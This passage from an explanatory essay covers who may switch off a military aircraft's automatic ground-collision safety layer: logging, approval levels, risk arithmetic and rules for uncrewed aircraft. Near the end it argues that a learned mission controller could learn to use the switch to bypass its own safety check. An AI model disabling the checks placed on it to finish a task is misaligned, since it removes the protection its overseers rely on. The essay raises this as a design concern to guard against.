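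Pilots' reports cannot replace recorded data. The captain of Flight 72 at first told investigators that he had tried both autopilots and neither had engaged. According to the ATSB, the flight recorder showed that one had engaged for 16 seconds before the crew disconnected it. The captain was dealing with many alarms, as a pilot under fire would be.

The equipment for better records already exists. The A330 carried a mandatory recorder that stored about 1,100 kinds of data and an optional one that stored about 250. Airlines routinely use the optional recorders to monitor their flights without waiting for an accident. A military safety layer could record every change of setting, along with the time, the old and new values, who or what made the change, and the aircraft's height and speed.

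While switched off, a layer could also log what it would have done. If a squadron's layer would have activated 40 times during attacks and 39 of those activations would have been false, the pilots have strong evidence for a different threshold. If a pilot recovered with half a second to spare, the log records a near miss that would not appear in any accident report. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a unit can use them to estimate availability on demand in months instead of decades.

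Recording each use of the switch is proven, but its effect on pilots' behaviour is less certain. Pilots who expect punishment for using the switch may leave the layer on when they should turn it off, or disable it in a way that leaves no record. An air force would get more accurate data if it used the records to adjust the layer rather than to discipline pilots.

### Who may approve a bypass, and for how long

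Chemical plants have the most developed rules. Besides the time limit and substitute precautions described earlier, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to authorise each bypass, show operators that it is active and log it.

Airlines do something similar with a minimum equipment list, which states what may be broken when an aircraft takes off and under what conditions. Depending on the item, the airline typically has three, ten or 120 days to repair it. EASA barred European airlines from returning the 737 MAX to service until they had added new conditions for failed flight control functions to their lists.

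These rules are practical enough that plants and airlines have used them for many years, but that history is not evidence of how many accidents they prevent. A permit can also become a formality.

The US armed forces require more senior approval for larger risks. Under MIL-STD-882E and the acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, but serious risks need approval from a programme executive officer and high risks from the service's acquisition executive. The standard's example scale rates the risk of an accident that destroys an aircraft or kills someone as serious if its probability over the life of an item is between one in a million and one in 1,000, and as high if the probability is greater.

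In the earlier example, an aircraft with the layer always on has a 0.08 per cent chance of hitting the ground over 4,000 sorties, which is a serious risk on this scale. If pilots turn the layer off at random on 5 per cent of sorties, the chance rises to about 0.28 per cent, which is a high risk. Standing permission to turn the layer off that often would therefore need approval from someone more senior than the original system did. But the standard covers the development and fielding of equipment, so a commander who gives such an order in wartime may never do this calculation.

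An air force could set a limit on use of the switch in advance, as plants do. Suppose it allows switching the layer off to double the residual risk at most. The layer could then be off for sorties that carry about 2 per cent of the total danger. If pilots used the switch at random, they could use it on one sortie in 49. If they used it only on sorties 13 times as dangerous as the rest, as in the earlier example, they could use it on about one in 600.

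The next table shows how a squadron might combine these practices.

| Change | Who approves it | When it ends | What replaces the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a tested reduced mode | Pilot | When the aircraft leaves low level | Better maps and a limit on bad-weather flying |
| Switch off because of a confirmed fault | Pilot | After landing, with a deadline for repair | A higher minimum altitude |
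| Switch off for one mission | Commander | At the end of the mission | A higher minimum altitude except during the attack |
| Standing permission for a unit | The official who accepts risks of that size | On a fixed date | Restrictions on missions while engineers correct the layer |

This scheme is only a proposal. It relies on altitude because a height limit keeps an aircraft clear of the ground even when the pilot isn't paying attention. Telling pilots to "be more careful" would replace the layer with human attention, which failed in Alaska and Tempe.

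An approval also needs events that reopen it before its end date, such as a software change, a move to different terrain or a near miss. The A330 procedure is a good model. It applied to a specific fault, regulators made it compulsory within about five weeks, and they revised it within eight days of a new incident. It was also due to end once the new software was installed, whereas the inhibition at Guam was approved without any condition that would end it.

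Even a well-run temporary measure may not work. The FAA described its 2018 order on the 737 MAX as an interim action, and a second aircraft crashed before Boeing had finished the permanent fix. Whoever approves a temporary measure should therefore consider how likely the danger is to recur before the permanent fix is ready, and whether the people involved can do what the measure requires.

### With no pilot aboard

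A crash matters less when an aircraft is uncrewed, but there is also no pilot aboard to stop a false activation. If the radio link adds two seconds and a remote operator needs two more to react, an aircraft diving at the rate in the earlier worked example falls 500 metres before the operator's command arrives. With that delay, a remote off switch is useless against a sudden false activation, so the layer has to be designed to limit the harm.

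The link also creates a risk that an enemy who can imitate the operator's command could remove the protection from a whole formation at once. Designers would need to authenticate the command and decide what happens if the link fails while the layer is off. The safest default is usually to restore the layer once the aircraft is back in the safe set.

The AI agent should have no access to the switch. A learned controller trained to complete missions could learn to use the switch to complete them, and the proof by Wan and colleagues no longer holds if a controller can bypass the check. The agent could still receive the layer's margin as an input, as a pilot sees the chevrons, and use it in planning.

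The US Air Force does not appear to have published who sets the safety thresholds on its new uncrewed combat aircraft, whether anyone can change them in flight or what the aircraft logs. Its reference architecture for these aircraft is meant to separate the mission software from the flight software, so that the service can replace one without the other. A safety layer that the mission software cannot alter would fit naturally at that boundary, but someone would still have to decide who may alter the layer. Directive 3000.09 leaves such details to each programme.

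Practices from crewed aircraft suggest some rules for switching a layer off, though nobody has publicly tested them on a combat drone. Engineers would set the thresholds and test a few modes before the mission. An operator could choose among those modes in flight but could not type in a new threshold, and switching the layer off completely would take two people. The aircraft would send each change to the ground as it happened, so the record would survive a crash.
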